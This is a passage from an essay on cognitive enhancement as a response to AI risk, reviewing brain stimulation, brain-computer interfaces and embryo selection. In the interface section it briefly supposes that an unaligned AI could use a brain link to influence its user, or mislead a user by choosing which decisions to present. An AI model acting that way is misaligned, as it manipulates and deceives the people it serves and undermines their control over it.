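Direct current has attracted the most interest. Chrysikou, Berryhill and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Transcranial Direct Current Brain Stimulation for Cognition*, describe rapid growth in research over the previous 15 years, with reports of better memory, attention, language and arithmetic. In 2015, Jared Horvath and colleagues had tested such reports by analysing every outcome that at least two research groups had measured after a single session in healthy adults. None of their 59 analyses showed a reliable effect.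 Other researchers objected that splitting the trials into so many analyses left only a few small trials in each, so a real effect could easily be missed.

In 2017, Jared Medina and Samuel Cason instead examined how far the significant results in published trials on healthy people fell below the usual 5% threshold. If an effect is real, many of those results should be far below the threshold rather than bunched just under it. Medina and Cason found no sign of a real effect. This answers the objection to Horvath's method fairly well, although direct current might still have an effect over many sessions.

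Alternating current has produced better results. In 2022, Shrey Grover and colleagues at Boston University tested it on 150 people aged 65 to 88, for 20 minutes a day on four days. The volunteers heard lists of 20 words and tried to recall them. Stimulation at 4 cycles a second over the parietal cortex, towards the back of the head, improved memory for the last words on the list, which people were still holding in mind. Stimulation at 60 cycles a second over the prefrontal cortex improved memory for the first words, which had already moved into longer-term storage. The gains lasted at least a month and were largest in people with weaker mental abilities. Memory declines with age, so this may be another case of restoring lost ability.

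In 2023 the same laboratory pooled 102 studies of alternating current, with 2,893 participants, and found modest to moderate improvements in memory, attention and reasoning, including in healthy young people. This is the most encouraging result for any kind of stimulation. But the studies averaged only 28 people each, so the published effects are probably larger, on average, than the real ones. In one of the best-known trials of reasoning, which Emiliano Santarnecchi and colleagues published in 2013, 20 volunteers solved puzzles faster while receiving the current but did not solve more of them.

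In the main recent trial of random noise, the improvement was again in speed. Zacharopoulos, Dehghani and colleagues (2025), in *Functional connectivity and GABAergic signaling modulate the enhancement effect of neurostimulation*, taught 72 young adults a new kind of arithmetic problem for 30 minutes a day over five days. One group received random noise over the prefrontal cortex, another received it over the parietal cortex, and a third received sham stimulation. The prefrontal group calculated about half a second faster than the sham group (95% interval 0.14 to 0.93 seconds). Practice alone cut calculation time by about 0.3 seconds a day, so the effect of the stimulation equalled a little less than two extra days of practice.

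The parietal group was about a third of a second faster than the sham group, but the difference was not statistically significant. Given the uncertainty, this result hardly differs from the prefrontal one, so the trial gives only weak evidence that the site of stimulation matters. The benefit came mainly in people whose frontal and parietal regions were less strongly connected at the start, and who normally learn this kind of arithmetic more slowly. This is good news for struggling learners, as Zacharopoulos and colleagues say, but it offers little to someone already excellent at mathematics.

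Magnetic stimulation is the only one of these methods strong enough to make neurons fire. In 2014 Bruce Luber and Sarah Lisanby counted more than 60 studies that reported faster or more accurate performance. Sometimes the pulses seem to help by disrupting a region that was interfering with the task. Also in 2014, Jane Wang and colleagues reported that five days of stimulation improved healthy adults' memory for pairs of faces and words. Joshua Hendrikse and colleagues tried a similar course in 2020 and found changes in brain connections but no improvement in memory.

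tsvibt suspects that magnetic stimulation just removes obstacles such as inhibitions, which he describes as "counting up from negative up to zero". People already have occasional hours at their best, he argues, and a treatment that gives them more of those hours will not let them understand anything they could never have understood before. The trials do not test this directly, but most of them fit it. The gains are in speed, alertness or memory, and where researchers have compared people, the weaker ones have usually gained most.

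### Why evolution left few easy gains

If a simple change made people smarter without drawbacks, evolution would probably have made it already. Supporters of augmentation call this Algernon's law, after Daniel Keyes's story *Flowers for Algernon* (1959), in which a mouse and then a man become brilliant after an operation and later lose what they gained.

A small change in a gene called COMT slows the breakdown of dopamine in the prefrontal cortex, so evolution could easily have given everybody more dopamine there. If more dopamine made people much cleverer without drawbacks, the slower version of the gene should have become nearly universal, and its carriers should do better on tests. But in people of European descent, only about half of all copies of the gene are the slower version, and when Jennifer Barnett and colleagues pooled the studies in 2008, they found little or no difference in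 test scores.

Brain stimulation can also have drawbacks. In 2013 Teresa Iuculano and Roi Cohen Kadosh, who also worked on the random-noise trial, taught volunteers a set of made-up symbols for numbers. Direct current over the parietal cortex helped them learn the symbols faster, but made their use of the symbols less automatic. Stimulating the prefrontal cortex did the reverse. The experiment had only 19 participants, but Algernon's law predicts such trade-offs, and few trials test for them.

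The law has important exceptions, which Nick Bostrom and the neuroscientist Anders Sandberg set out in 2009 and tsvibt lists in a similar form. One is that conditions have changed since humans evolved. The brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy, so a brain that needed more was once dangerous, but now people could just eat more. Amphetamine suppresses the appetite, a drawback that also matters less when food is plentiful. Another exception is that people value things besides having descendants, which is all that evolution selects for. Natural selection would work against a change that made people brilliant but slightly less fertile, even though tsvibt would consider it an improvement.

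Other exceptions are improvements that evolution could not make or has not finished making. It had no metal or wires with which to connect a brain to an electrode. Natural selection is also slow and imperfect, so many slightly harmful genetic variants remain in the population. Deliberate selection could remove them faster, which is a large part of the case for genetic methods.

These exceptions mostly don't apply to stimulant drugs and weak currents, because those mostly adjust how alert or excitable the brain is, and the brain already adjusts that from minute to minute. Algernon's law is a rule of thumb and can't rule out a drug that makes people much smarter without a drawback. But it does mean that a report of such a gain from altering one brain chemical needs much better evidence than a trial of 40 people.

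### What a few points would be worth

tsvibt's verdict on nootropics, as people call drugs and supplements for thinking, is "weaksauce". Other people think the search for geniuses has distracted everyone from more modest gains. *Social Policy and Cognitive Enhancement* describes a debate that concentrated misleadingly on drugs to raise intelligence to superhuman levels, and cites calls to return to improvements within the normal range.

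Small gains can matter a great deal when enough people get them. In another 2009 paper, Bostrom and Sandberg quote an estimate that one extra IQ point raises a man's income by 2.1% and a woman's by 3.6%. That probably overstates the benefit to society, because some of the extra income comes from getting jobs that others would have had. The estimate also describes lasting differences between people rather than the effects of a drug that wears off in a few hours.

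Iodised salt is a better example. American companies began selling it in 1924, when many parts of the country had too little iodine in the soil and water. James Feyrer and colleagues studied men who joined the army in the Second World War. The researchers had no individual test scores, but they knew the army sent higher scorers to the air forces. Men from iodine-poor areas were more likely to be sent there if they had been born after iodised salt arrived. Feyrer and colleagues estimated that the salt had raised the IQ of the most deficient quarter of the population by about 15 points, or nearly 4 points averaged over the whole country.

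Education also raises IQ more than the drugs do. In 2018, Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob pooled data on more than 600,000 people and found that each extra year of education raised IQ scores by 1 to 5 points, and the effects seemed to last into old age. Psychologists still disagree about how much of this gain is in general ability. But a government that wanted to raise the average IQ by 3 points would do better to spend its money on iodizing salt, replacing lead pipes and funding schools than on methylphenidate.

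People who support augmentation as a response to the dangers of AI care more about the most able people than about the average. A 3-point gain for everyone would more than double the number with IQs above 160, so even weak augmentation could matter if people at 157 gained as much as people at 90. Most of the evidence above suggests that they gain less. If everyone below 100 gained 6 points and nobody else gained any, the average would still rise by 3 points, but the number above 160 would not change.

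By tsvibt's arithmetic, a strong method that raised IQ by 3 standard deviations in only 1% of the population would multiply the number of people with IQs above 160 by about 50. He estimates very roughly that a weak method would need 100 times as many users to have the same effect. Weak methods also do not spread easily, even when they work. For example, sleep is free and plainly improves thinking, yet a quarter or more of American adults sleep badly.

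Several weak methods might add up to a strong one. Doubling the dose of a stimulant won't produce a strong effect, because at some point more of the drug makes people perform worse. Two drugs that both act on dopamine probably won't add up either, for the same reason. tsvibt thinks very different treatments might combine better, and suspects that a determined, well-organised search would find some worthwhile weak methods that others have missed. But detecting the effect of each one would require a trial with hundreds of people, and testing combinations would require even more people.

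Engelbart hoped to use small gains to find larger ones. tsvibt imagines a field of five researchers and asks whether one of them should therefore work on weak methods first. If one did, the other four would each have to become 25% more productive just to make up for the loss, and no drug or device in these trials comes close to that. The calculation doesn't apply to existing drugs, which the researchers could simply take.

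Stimulants would mostly help researchers work harder. People who take them stay awake, persist for longer and make more moves, and for some tired or distracted researchers that could be worth more than 3 IQ points. But AI already supplies effort cheaply, as Chen and colleagues found when they set agents to work on alignment. The scarce ability is knowing which problems and answers are worth the effort, and none of these trials found a drug or form of brain stimulation that improves it.

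## Whether brain-computer interfaces can raise intelligence or let people keep pace with AI

Drugs and weak electrical currents are meant to make a person's existing brain work better, whereas a brain-computer interface could connect that brain to a machine that engineers can keep improving. Some of the technology's best-known backers hope it will let people live with superhuman AI without having to stop AI development first.

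### The case for merging

Elon Musk founded Neuralink in 2016 to build brain implants. He expects computers to surpass people at everything, and Daily Maverick quotes him as saying that playing one at Go is "like trying to fight Zeus". In his view, people already do part of their thinking with phones and laptops, but slowly, because they have to type or speak their input. Musk calls this the "bandwidth problem", according to a magazine article cited in *The unbearable slowness of being* (Bownds, 2025). He thinks a fast enough link could make AI an extra layer of a person's own mind.

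Altman, in *The Merge*, an essay of 2017, gave a different reason. Two species that both want to be dominant will come into conflict, he argued, so a merger is "probably our best-case scenario". He thought it had already begun, because phones tell people what to do and algorithms shape what they think. It could involve electrodes or just a very close friendship with a chatbot. Without a successful merger, he guessed, humanity would be the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence. (A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over control.)

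This position is most attractive to people who think a slowdown is hopeless. Merging needs no treaty, it would work on adults, and patients who need implants for medical reasons give companies a way to pay for the early research. Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* argues that limits on AI would require unprecedented surveillance and coercion. The essay predicts that humanity will accept the risks of AI instead, and lists a faster fusion of people and machines among the breakthroughs humanity would need to keep its grasp on the world.

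But a fast connection to an AI does not change the AI's goals. Altman's argument about conflict works only if the person and the machine end up with the same goals, which requires solving the alignment problem. If their goals differ, a link that can write to the brain gives the AI a new way to influence its user.

In January 2026 Altman and five co-founders launched Merge Labs with $252 million from OpenAI and other investors. TechInformed reported a valuation of about $850 million. OpenAI wrote in *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) that it invested because technology becomes more useful whenever people gain a more direct way to express what they want. Alex Blania, another founder, told Core Memory in *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take On Fusing Humans* that the kind of device Merge Labs wants to build is as important as AGI, and that no existing approach was on track to achieve what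 the founders want.

### How an implant works

A neuron fires by producing an electrical pulse, or spike, that lasts about a thousandth of a second. An electrode can detect the spike if it is within roughly a tenth of a millimetre of the neuron. In *The Merge*, Vance describes how Noland Arbaugh, who is paralysed from the neck down, received Neuralink's first implant in January 2024. A surgeon removed a disc of skull, and a robot sewed fine threads into his motor cortex, the region that controls movement. The implant's 64 threads carry a total of 1,024 electrodes.

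The implant measures the voltage at each of its 1,024 electrodes about 20,000 times a second and records each measurement as a 10-bit number, which produces about 200 million bits a second. Its radio can send only about 1 million bits a second. *Bidirectional Wireless Communication for Weakly Coupled Implantable Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026) recounts that Neuralink challenged programmers to shrink the data 200-fold without losing any. Later analysis showed that background noise in the signal limits lossless compression to less than about tenfold. The implant therefore has to discard most of the detail and send little more than the times at which spikes occur.

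Software then has to learn what the spikes mean. The user watches a cursor and imagines moving it, while the software records which electrodes become busier for each direction. The simplest decoder is a weighted sum:

cursor speed to the right = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ,

where r is the firing rate at an electrode and w is how strongly that electrode's activity goes with moving right. A second sum gives the speed upwards. The user sees the cursor go wrong and corrects it, so the brain learns to work with the software as well. Speech decoders use more complicated mathematics. They estimate which of about 40 English speech sounds a person is trying to make, and a language model picks the likeliest words.

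The reverse path uses small pulses of current to make neurons near an electrode fire. It is much cruder, because one pulse can excite hundreds of neurons at once, but it can still be very useful. A cochlear implant stimulates the hearing nerve at about 20 points, and most users learn to follow speech with it. BCI Intel (2026) counts more than 200,000 people with deep brain stimulators, which treat conditions such as Parkinson's disease. In 2021 Sharlene Flesher and colleagues gave a paralysed man a sense of touch from a robot hand by stimulating the part of his brain that handles touch. With this feedback, he took about 10 seconds to pick up and move an object, compared with 21 without it.

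### Who has implants, and what they can do

About 100 people had research implants for movement or communication by March 2026, according to BCI Intel. These are the main devices:

| Device | Electrodes | Where they sit | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utah array (Blackrock Neurotech) | About 100 per array, often several arrays | In the cortex | About 50 since 2004 |
| N1 (Neuralink) | 1,024 | In the cortex | More than 30 by November 2026 |
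| Stentrode (Synchron) | 16 | In a blood vessel beside the motor cortex | 10 by March 2026 |
| Connexus (Paradromics) | 421 | In the cortex | US regulators allowed a first long-term trial in November 2025 |
| StairMed (Shanghai) | 64 | In the cortex | First person in March 2025 |
| Beinao-1 (Beijing) | 128 | On the membrane around the brain | At least 5 by mid-2025 |
| NEO (Tsinghua University) | 8 | On the membrane around the brain | First person in October 2023 |

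Devices that stay out of the brain tissue are safer to implant but pick up a less detailed signal. Surgeons insert Synchron's device through a vein in the neck, without opening the skull. Its users can click and scroll but can't control a robot arm finger by finger.

Neuralink has grown quickly for a maker of brain implants, though more slowly than Musk planned. In January 2025 it had three users and he expected 20 to 30 more that year, according to Fortune's *Musk says Neuralink implanted third patient with brain device* (2025). BCI Intel lists 21 people in Neuralink's main study by March 2026. On 25 November the company said it had permission from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for a pivotal trial, the kind a company runs to seek approval for sale. People with ALS, a disease that gradually paralyses them, may be eligible. Silverman's *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting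 Computer Chips in Human Brain* (2026) reports that the implant is still experimental and that Neuralink has not announced how many people will take part or for how long.

Researchers measure cursor control with a grid of squares, one of which lights up. The user's score is

bits per second = log₂(N − 1) × (right clicks − wrong clicks) ÷ seconds,

where N is the number of squares. With 900 squares, one right click is worth 9.8 bits. Most of Arbaugh's threads slipped out of his brain within weeks of the operation, but Neuralink rewrote the software and he went on to score 8 bits per second. The company's own engineers scored about 10 with an ordinary mouse. An implant has therefore brought a paralysed man close to the performance of people with working hands, which is a great achievement, but has not taken anyone far beyond it.

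Speech implants have also improved a great deal. Each of these results comes from one person who could no longer speak intelligibly:

| Team | Electrodes used | Vocabulary | Words per minute | Words wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Francis Willett and colleagues, 2023 | 128 in the cortex | 125,000 | 62 | 24% |
| Sean Metzger and colleagues, 2023 | 253 on its surface | 1,024 | 78 | 25% |
| Nicholas Card and colleagues, 2024 | 256 in the cortex | 125,000 | 32 | 2.5% |

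Ordinary conversation runs at about 150 words a minute. Card's volunteer, a man with ALS, used his implant for more than 248 hours over eight months, mostly to talk with family, friends and colleagues. All three volunteers had to try to speak, whether aloud or silently. In 2025 Erin Kunz and colleagues decoded sentences that people only imagined saying, though even the best result had about a quarter of the words wrong. Neuralink is attempting the same thing, and Myle reports in *Neuralink's Brain Implant Turned Imagined Speech Into Audible Words* that its system has spoken imagined words in the voice a patient had before the illness. The company has not yet published detailed results.

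The trials closest to augmentation try to improve memory. In a 2018 study, Robert Hampson and colleagues worked with epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in the hippocampus, a region essential for new memories, to locate the source of their seizures. The volunteers saw a picture and had to pick it out from several others a little later. The researchers recorded signals passing from one part of the hippocampus to the next, and used the trials that volunteers answered correctly to build a model that predicted the second part's firing from the first part's. Then they stimulated the second part in the predicted pattern while eight volunteers looked at new pictures. Performance improved by about 37% over its earlier level on this test and 35% on a longer one.

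A successor trial had weaker results. In 2024 Brent Roeder and colleagues tested fixed stimulation patterns meant to strengthen memory for particular kinds of picture, such as animals or buildings, in 14 people with epilepsy. Stimulation significantly changed performance in 22% of the combinations of person and category, and about a third of those changes were for the worse. The results were better in people with impaired memory who received stimulation on both sides of the brain. Using a different method, Youssef Ezzyat and colleagues found a similar limit. Stimulation helped people remember words when their brains were storing information poorly, but tended to hurt when they were storing it well. Epilepsy often damages memory, so these trials give good reason to hope that stimulation can treat impaired memory, but little reason to expect it to improve an excellent memory.

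### Whether the cable is the bottleneck

In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, the neuroscientists Zheng and Meister (2024) tested the idea that people have far more in their heads than they can express. They estimated how many different actions a person could take in a given time, ignoring variations that don't affect the task, such as how hard a typist hits a key.

A very good typist types 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second. English is so predictable that a reader can usually guess the next letter, so each character adds only about one bit of information, compared with five or more if all the dozens of keys on a keyboard were equally likely. The typist therefore produces about 10 bits per second. Typists depend on this predictability and slow down sharply when copying random letters.

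Perhaps fingers are just slow, so Zheng and Meister also looked at feats in which people take information in without having to type or say it:

| Task | Information | Time | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorising a scrambled Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded | 65 bits | 5.5 seconds | 12 |
| Memorising the order of a pack of cards | 226 bits | 12.7 seconds | 18 |
| Memorising a list of zeros and ones | 1,467 bits | 5 minutes | 5 |

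These world-class performers take in information about as slowly as a typist produces it. The cells in one eye can transmit more than a billion bits a second, but the brain discards nearly all of that, and Zheng and Meister do not know why a person with billions of neurons can use so little of it. In Scientific American, they call the feeling that we have much richer thoughts than we can express "the Musk illusion". Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, reports their half-joking prediction that typing through a Neuralink with an enormous number of electrodes may be about as fast as a phone call.

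The estimate of 10 bits per second is rough. The tasks listed in support of it range from about 5 to 50 bits per second, with reading at 28 to 45. Speech comes to 13 if each letter carries one bit, as the typing calculation assumes, but another research group estimated 39 by counting syllables and taking less account of context. Even the higher estimates don't support the hope of a link thousands of times faster, because 50 bits per second is still a tiny fraction of what the eyes deliver.

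A more serious objection is that the tasks leave out most of what the brain does. In Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025), the neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight" but said that unconscious processes such as walking could show much higher rates. Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski argue that the unconscious control of movement engages most of the neurons in the nervous system, as Xie and Alanwar (2026) describe in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*. Matt Angle, who runs Paradromics, agrees, and estimates in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces* that posture alone takes about 465 bits per second.

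This is a good reason to build implants with many electrodes. Someone with a robot arm needs smooth control of every joint, and a phone call can't provide that. But it does not support the case for merging with AI, since the bits that keep a person upright are not thoughts that a faster connection could convey. Angle himself thinks the slow rate counts against stories of human transcendence.

Jiang, a biomedical engineer, points out that all the measurements come from people using their bodies, so a faster stream of plans or meanings might exist inside the brain without showing up in behaviour. Nobody has measured one. Jiang doubts that it would be thousands of times faster, because the brain evolved to control a body and its rhythms have stayed much the same in mammals of very different sizes. Reading more of the brain's activity can also pick up words that a person prepares but decides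 not to say. The user then has to confirm which words they mean, and the more a device can read, the more its speed depends on how quickly they can do so. To avoid decoding unintended words, Kunz's team had a volunteer imagine a password before the decoder would start.

More important for augmentation, the speed of output seldom limits a researcher's work. A 6,000-word scientific paper has about 30,000 characters, or about 30,000 bits at Zheng and Meister's estimate of one bit per character. Typing it at 10 bits per second would take 50 minutes. If the research took a year, an infinitely fast link from brain to page would have saved less than an hour.

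A supporter of merging with AI could fairly reply that researchers exchange far more with their computers than the final text. They also search, read, calculate and try things out, and Licklider found in 1960 that such preparation took up most of his thinking time. Faster exchanges might let researchers explore more ideas, but AI already does much of this preparation from a typed request, and the researcher still has to understand the results.

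### Restoring a function and adding one

Merge Labs' Sumner Norman says restoration and augmentation "live on a continuum". He expects devices that restore lost abilities to give people new ones later. Other medical treatments have expanded from restoration to augmentation. Many cosmetic operations began as repairs to injured faces, and people without any disorder now take stimulants.

Implants that restore movement or speech have a great advantage over implants meant to add a new mental ability, because a paralysed person's brain still produces the commands and a decoder only has to find them. Similarly, a cochlear implant sends signals to a brain that already has regions for hearing, although a child born deaf has to receive it early for the best results. For a new mental ability, there may be no signal to read and no brain region ready to process one.

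The brain can learn to use some new signals. Xie and Alanwar mention experiments in which blind people learned to see, in a limited way, through a camera that pressed its picture onto the skin of their backs. In 2013 Eric Thomson and colleagues connected an infrared detector to the touch region of rats' brains. After about a month the rats could find an infrared light, which rats normally cannot see. There is no obvious reason why people could not gain a new sense too.

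Giving people a new sense is still far from helping them understand hard problems better. The brain's ability to learn to use an interface also has limits. In 2014 Patrick Sadtler and colleagues taught monkeys to move a cursor with their brains, then changed the decoder that translated neural activity into movement. The monkeys adapted within hours if the new decoder relied on patterns of activity that their neurons already produced together, but mostly failed if it required new patterns. The same group later found that monkeys could form some new patterns after days of practice.

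Jiang uses piano playing to explain why nobody could download a skill. A pattern copied from a pianist's cortex would have to fit the recipient's hands, muscles, sense of touch and habits of correcting mistakes, all of which practice adjusts together. Stimulation might speed up learning, but the recipient would still have to practise. Jiang leaves open whether an implant could write facts or abstract ideas into the brain. That ability would matter much more to an alignment researcher than downloading a physical skill, but scientists don't know what an implant should write because they don't know how the brain stores an abstract idea.

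### Linking brain areas, or brains

tsvibt dismisses ordinary brain-computer interfaces as "weaksauce" for much the same reason. The computer has to transform the brain's signals into something useful for thinking before it sends them back, and no programmer knows what that transformation should be. He prefers to connect brain tissue to other brain tissue and let the neurons work out how to use the link, as they do when a brain grows.

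One version would put electrodes in several areas of one brain and connect them through wires or optical fibre. About half of the human brain is white matter, the long fibres that carry signals between distant areas, compared with about a tenth in rodents. These fibres take a lot of resources to maintain, so they must have provided some benefit to have evolved. Artificial connections could be faster and take up less room. tsvibt guesses that a major effect on problem-solving would need more than a million connections, whereas current implants provide fewer than 10,000.

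There is some evidence against the idea. The corpus callosum, the brain's largest bundle of long fibres, joins its two halves with about 200 million fibres. Surgeons sometimes cut it to control severe epilepsy, and patients' IQ scores usually change little, so adding a million connections may not raise IQ much. But people born without a corpus callosum often have trouble with complex, unfamiliar problems even if their IQ is normal, and those are the problems tsvibt cares about. A brain that grew up with extra connections might also benefit more than an adult's would.

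Going from a thousand electrodes to a million would create a lot of heat. A million electrodes, each producing 200,000 bits a second, would produce 200 billion bits a second. Radio links like those in today's implants use about 100 trillionths of a joule per bit, so sending everything would take 20 watts, as much as the whole brain uses. Sending only the spikes over a radio 100 times more efficient would take about a thousandth of a watt. But Neuralink reported in 2019 that each channel's amplifier used about 5 millionths of a watt, so a million amplifiers would still use 5 watts, which would produce far too much heat for one small implant.

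Electrodes also damage the brain. Researchers call the number of neurons a device kills for each one it records its "butcher number", and tsvibt says that for current electrodes it is above one. If the number were two, a million connections would destroy 2 million of the cortex's 16 billion neurons, which is fewer than ageing destroys in a month by one well-known estimate. If it were 100, they would destroy 100 million, all in the areas the surgeon wanted to improve. Implants can also cause bleeding and infection, and scar tissue can weaken the signal over the years.

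Merge Labs hopes to avoid electrodes by putting proteins into neurons to make their activity visible to ultrasound. Ultrasound can reach many centimetres into the brain and pick out details a tenth of a millimetre across. A cube of cortex that size contains a few dozen neurons, so the picture would be coarser than an electrode's but would cover far more of the brain. Delivering the proteins would probably require gene therapy. Core Memory points out that no existing therapy spreads widely enough through the brain, and that a dose for an adult would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. Blania expects the work to take many years.

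tsvibt's other version would connect two people. He thinks this might need about a hundredth as many connections, which would bring it within reach of implants not much larger than today's. Two linked people could exchange signals faster than they can talk, and might share half-formed ideas that neither could put into words. He is not sure that this would make them much better at philosophy, but considers it worth trying.

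Experiments linking brains have so far been very simple. In 2013 Miguel Pais-Vieira and colleagues linked pairs of rats so that when one pressed the correct lever, the other received stimulation based on the first rat's brain activity. The second rat then chose the correct lever about 64% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. In 2019 Linxing Preston Jiang and colleagues used scalp electrodes and magnetic pulses to link people in groups of three to play a game like Tetris. Two players could see where a falling block had to go, and each sent the third the message "rotate" or "don't rotate". The groups made the correct choice 81% of the time. Each message carried at most one bit and took several seconds, which is much slower than speech.

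### Whether enhanced people could keep up

On the If Anyone Builds It website, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people with implants could not keep pace with AI even if engineers solved all these problems. Screens already deliver information in a form the brain handles well, they say, and keyboards and steering wheels are hard to beat for output. To do better, an implant would have to connect new knowledge to a person's existing beliefs and skills, and scientists are far from understanding the "data format" in which the brain holds them. Even a person who could download experiences and control ten computers by thought would be competing with an AI that did so ten thousand times faster and controlled a million computers.

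Chess gives some support to this view. In 2005 two amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament against teams that included grandmasters, because they knew when to trust each machine. Chess programs have since become so strong that a human partner adds little or nothing. Musk himself has pointed out that a phone can now beat the world champion. Someone with an implant connected to that phone would beat the champion by playing the moves the phone chose.

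The argument depends on the human part of the pair staying roughly as it is while the AI part improves without limit. Supporters of merging could answer that people only need to direct the AI, not match it. At 10 bits per second, someone could in principle make ten yes-or-no choices every second. But an AI that does a year's thinking in an hour would have to decide which choices to put to its user and how to describe them, so the user would be relying on it to be honest. An implant might help a person direct an aligned AI, but it would be little protection against one that isn't aligned.

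It also assumes that nobody restrains AI. In *The Gentle Singularity*, published in June 2025, Altman imagined AI speeding up science so much that a breakthrough in materials might lead to "true high-bandwidth brain-computer interfaces" a year later. He suggested solving the alignment problem first. In this scenario the interface arrives after very powerful AI, so people would have to make the AI safe without it.

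If governments did halt AI, implants would no longer have to keep pace with it, and engineers could spend decades working on heat, scarring and the number of connections. Yudkowsky and Soares want that research to go ahead, but they warn that scientists who began to decode how the brain stores thoughts might give AI researchers a useful idea long before producing a working implant.

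## Genetic methods and why many proponents prefer them

Engineers would probably have to learn how the brain stores ideas before they could build an implant that improves thinking. Genetic methods don't require this. Billions of people already differ in DNA and ability, so researchers can look for the variants that are more common among those who do well on tests. tsvibt calls this copying nature's work. A list of such variants is enough to estimate which of two embryos is more likely to become the cleverer adult, though nobody could design a mind from it. The list should also be much less useful to AI researchers than knowledge of how the brain stores ideas.

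### How a polygenic score works

Most of the variants that affect intelligence change it by a small fraction of an IQ point, so researchers compare hundreds of thousands of people to estimate their effects. A polygenic score adds the effects up:

score = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₙxₙ,

where x is the number of copies of a variant that a person carries (0, 1 or 2) and b is its estimated effect. A variant can improve the prediction without doing anything itself, if people usually inherit it together with a neighbour that does. tsvibt cites a score that explains just over 12% of the variation in IQ. The square root of 0.12 is about 0.35, which is the score's correlation with IQ.

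Parents can already use such scores during in vitro fertilisation (IVF). The clinic takes a few cells from each embryo, a laboratory reads the DNA, and the parents choose the embryo with the highest score. With ten embryos, the expected gain over choosing at random is

1.54 × 0.71 × 0.35 × 15 ≈ 5.7 IQ points.

The highest of ten random draws from a normal curve averages 1.54 SD above the mean. Siblings have half as much genetic variance as the whole population, so their scores spread 0.71 times as widely (the square root of a half). Multiplying by 0.35 converts a gain in the score into a gain in IQ, and multiplying by 15 converts SDs into points.

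| Variation in IQ that the score explains | 5 embryos | 10 embryos | 100 embryos | 1,000 embryos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.8 | 3.6 | 5.9 | 7.7 |
| 12% | 4.3 | 5.7 | 9.2 | 11.9 |
| 33% | 7.1 | 9.4 | 15.3 | 19.8 |

Going from ten embryos to a thousand only about doubles the gain. A better score would also help, but doubling the gain that way would require explaining four times as much variation. The bottom row is close to the limit that the essayist Gwern estimated in *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* for common variants and the IQ tests then in use.

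### Why real gains are smaller

Polygenic scores predict differences between strangers better than differences between siblings. Parents with genetic variants associated with more schooling tend to have had more schooling themselves, and may give their children more books and a richer home. A score partly measures the effect of that home, which doesn't help parents choose between embryos that would all grow up in the same one. In *Comparing Within- and Between-Family Polygenic Score Prediction*, Selzam, Ritchie and colleagues (2019) add that groups with different ancestry may also live in different conditions, and that people tend to marry people like themselves.

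The problem is worst for education. *Sibling validation of polygenic risk scores and complex trait prediction* reported that differences in score correlated with differences in schooling at 0.26 for pairs of strangers and 0.09 for siblings. Polygenic scores for IQ weaken less. Recent studies put their effect within families at 80 to 88% of their effect among strangers, which would reduce the 5.7 points to about 4.5 or 5.

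IVF itself reduces the gain further. A typical cycle produces five usable embryos, older women have fewer, and the embryo with the best score may fail to implant. Gwern modelled these losses for two groups of real patients, using the best polygenic score of 2016, which would give a gain of about 3 IQ points from ten embryos without them. The average gain was 0.39 points in one group and 0.68 in the other. Parents also care about other traits, and if they gave equal weight to IQ and three unrelated traits, they would get half the gain in each that they could get by selecting for it alone.

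Any one child's gain can also differ widely from the average. Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019), in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, considered average parents with ten embryos and a score that explained 15% of the variation in IQ. The chosen child's expected IQ was about 106, but the 95% range ran from 88 to 125, and the child had about a one in four chance of being below average. The team also examined 28 large families with grown children. The child with the top score for height was the tallest in only a quarter of these families, according to Carmi Lab's *Questions and answers on our paper*.

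### What researchers and companies promise

Estimates of the IQ gain from choosing among ten embryos have ranged from about 3 points to more than 11, mainly because they assume genetic scores of different accuracy. In *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, Shulman and Bostrom (2014) expected selection alone to have significant but probably not drastic effects over 50 years. *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016) describes their simulation, in which embryos varied with a standard deviation of 7.5 IQ points and parents could select on all of that variation. The best of ten embryos was therefore expected to be 11.5 points above average (1.54 × 7.5). Karavani and colleagues used a real score that explained only 4.3% of the variation in IQ, and found a gain of about 3 points from ten embryos and 2.5 from five.

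In *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, the geneticist Sasha Gusev, a critic of the industry, estimates that selecting from ten embryos would gain 3.5 IQ points with an existing public polygenic score and 6 with the best possible one. He notes that people's IQ scores change by 8 points on average when they retake the test a month later. A University of Melbourne article also puts the gain at "perhaps a few IQ points" and calls the predictions extremely uncertain.

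Companies promise somewhat more. *How to Make Superbabies*, a LessWrong post in favour of genetic enhancement, gives 3 to 7 points for Heliospect's service, depending mostly on the number of embryos. *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection*, an article on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives 6 to 9 for Herasight's.

Herasight's range has some support. The strongest published genetic score for IQ correlates at 0.36 within families with results on a 13-question reasoning test. Such a short test measures ability imprecisely, and correcting for this raises the correlation to about 0.45, which would give a gain of 7 IQ points from selecting among ten embryos. The correction is reasonable because parents care about their child's ability rather than the result of one short test. But the score's developers sell it and keep its formula secret, so outsiders can't fully check it.

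The critics and the companies are therefore only a few points apart, and even 9 points is far short of strong augmentation.

### Choosing again and again

Shulman and Bostrom thought selection could do much more if scientists learned to make eggs and sperm from stem cells. They would then

1. score a number of embryos and pick the best;
2. take stem cells from those embryos and turn them into eggs and sperm, within six months or less;
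3. combine these to make new embryos;
4. repeat until the changes are large.

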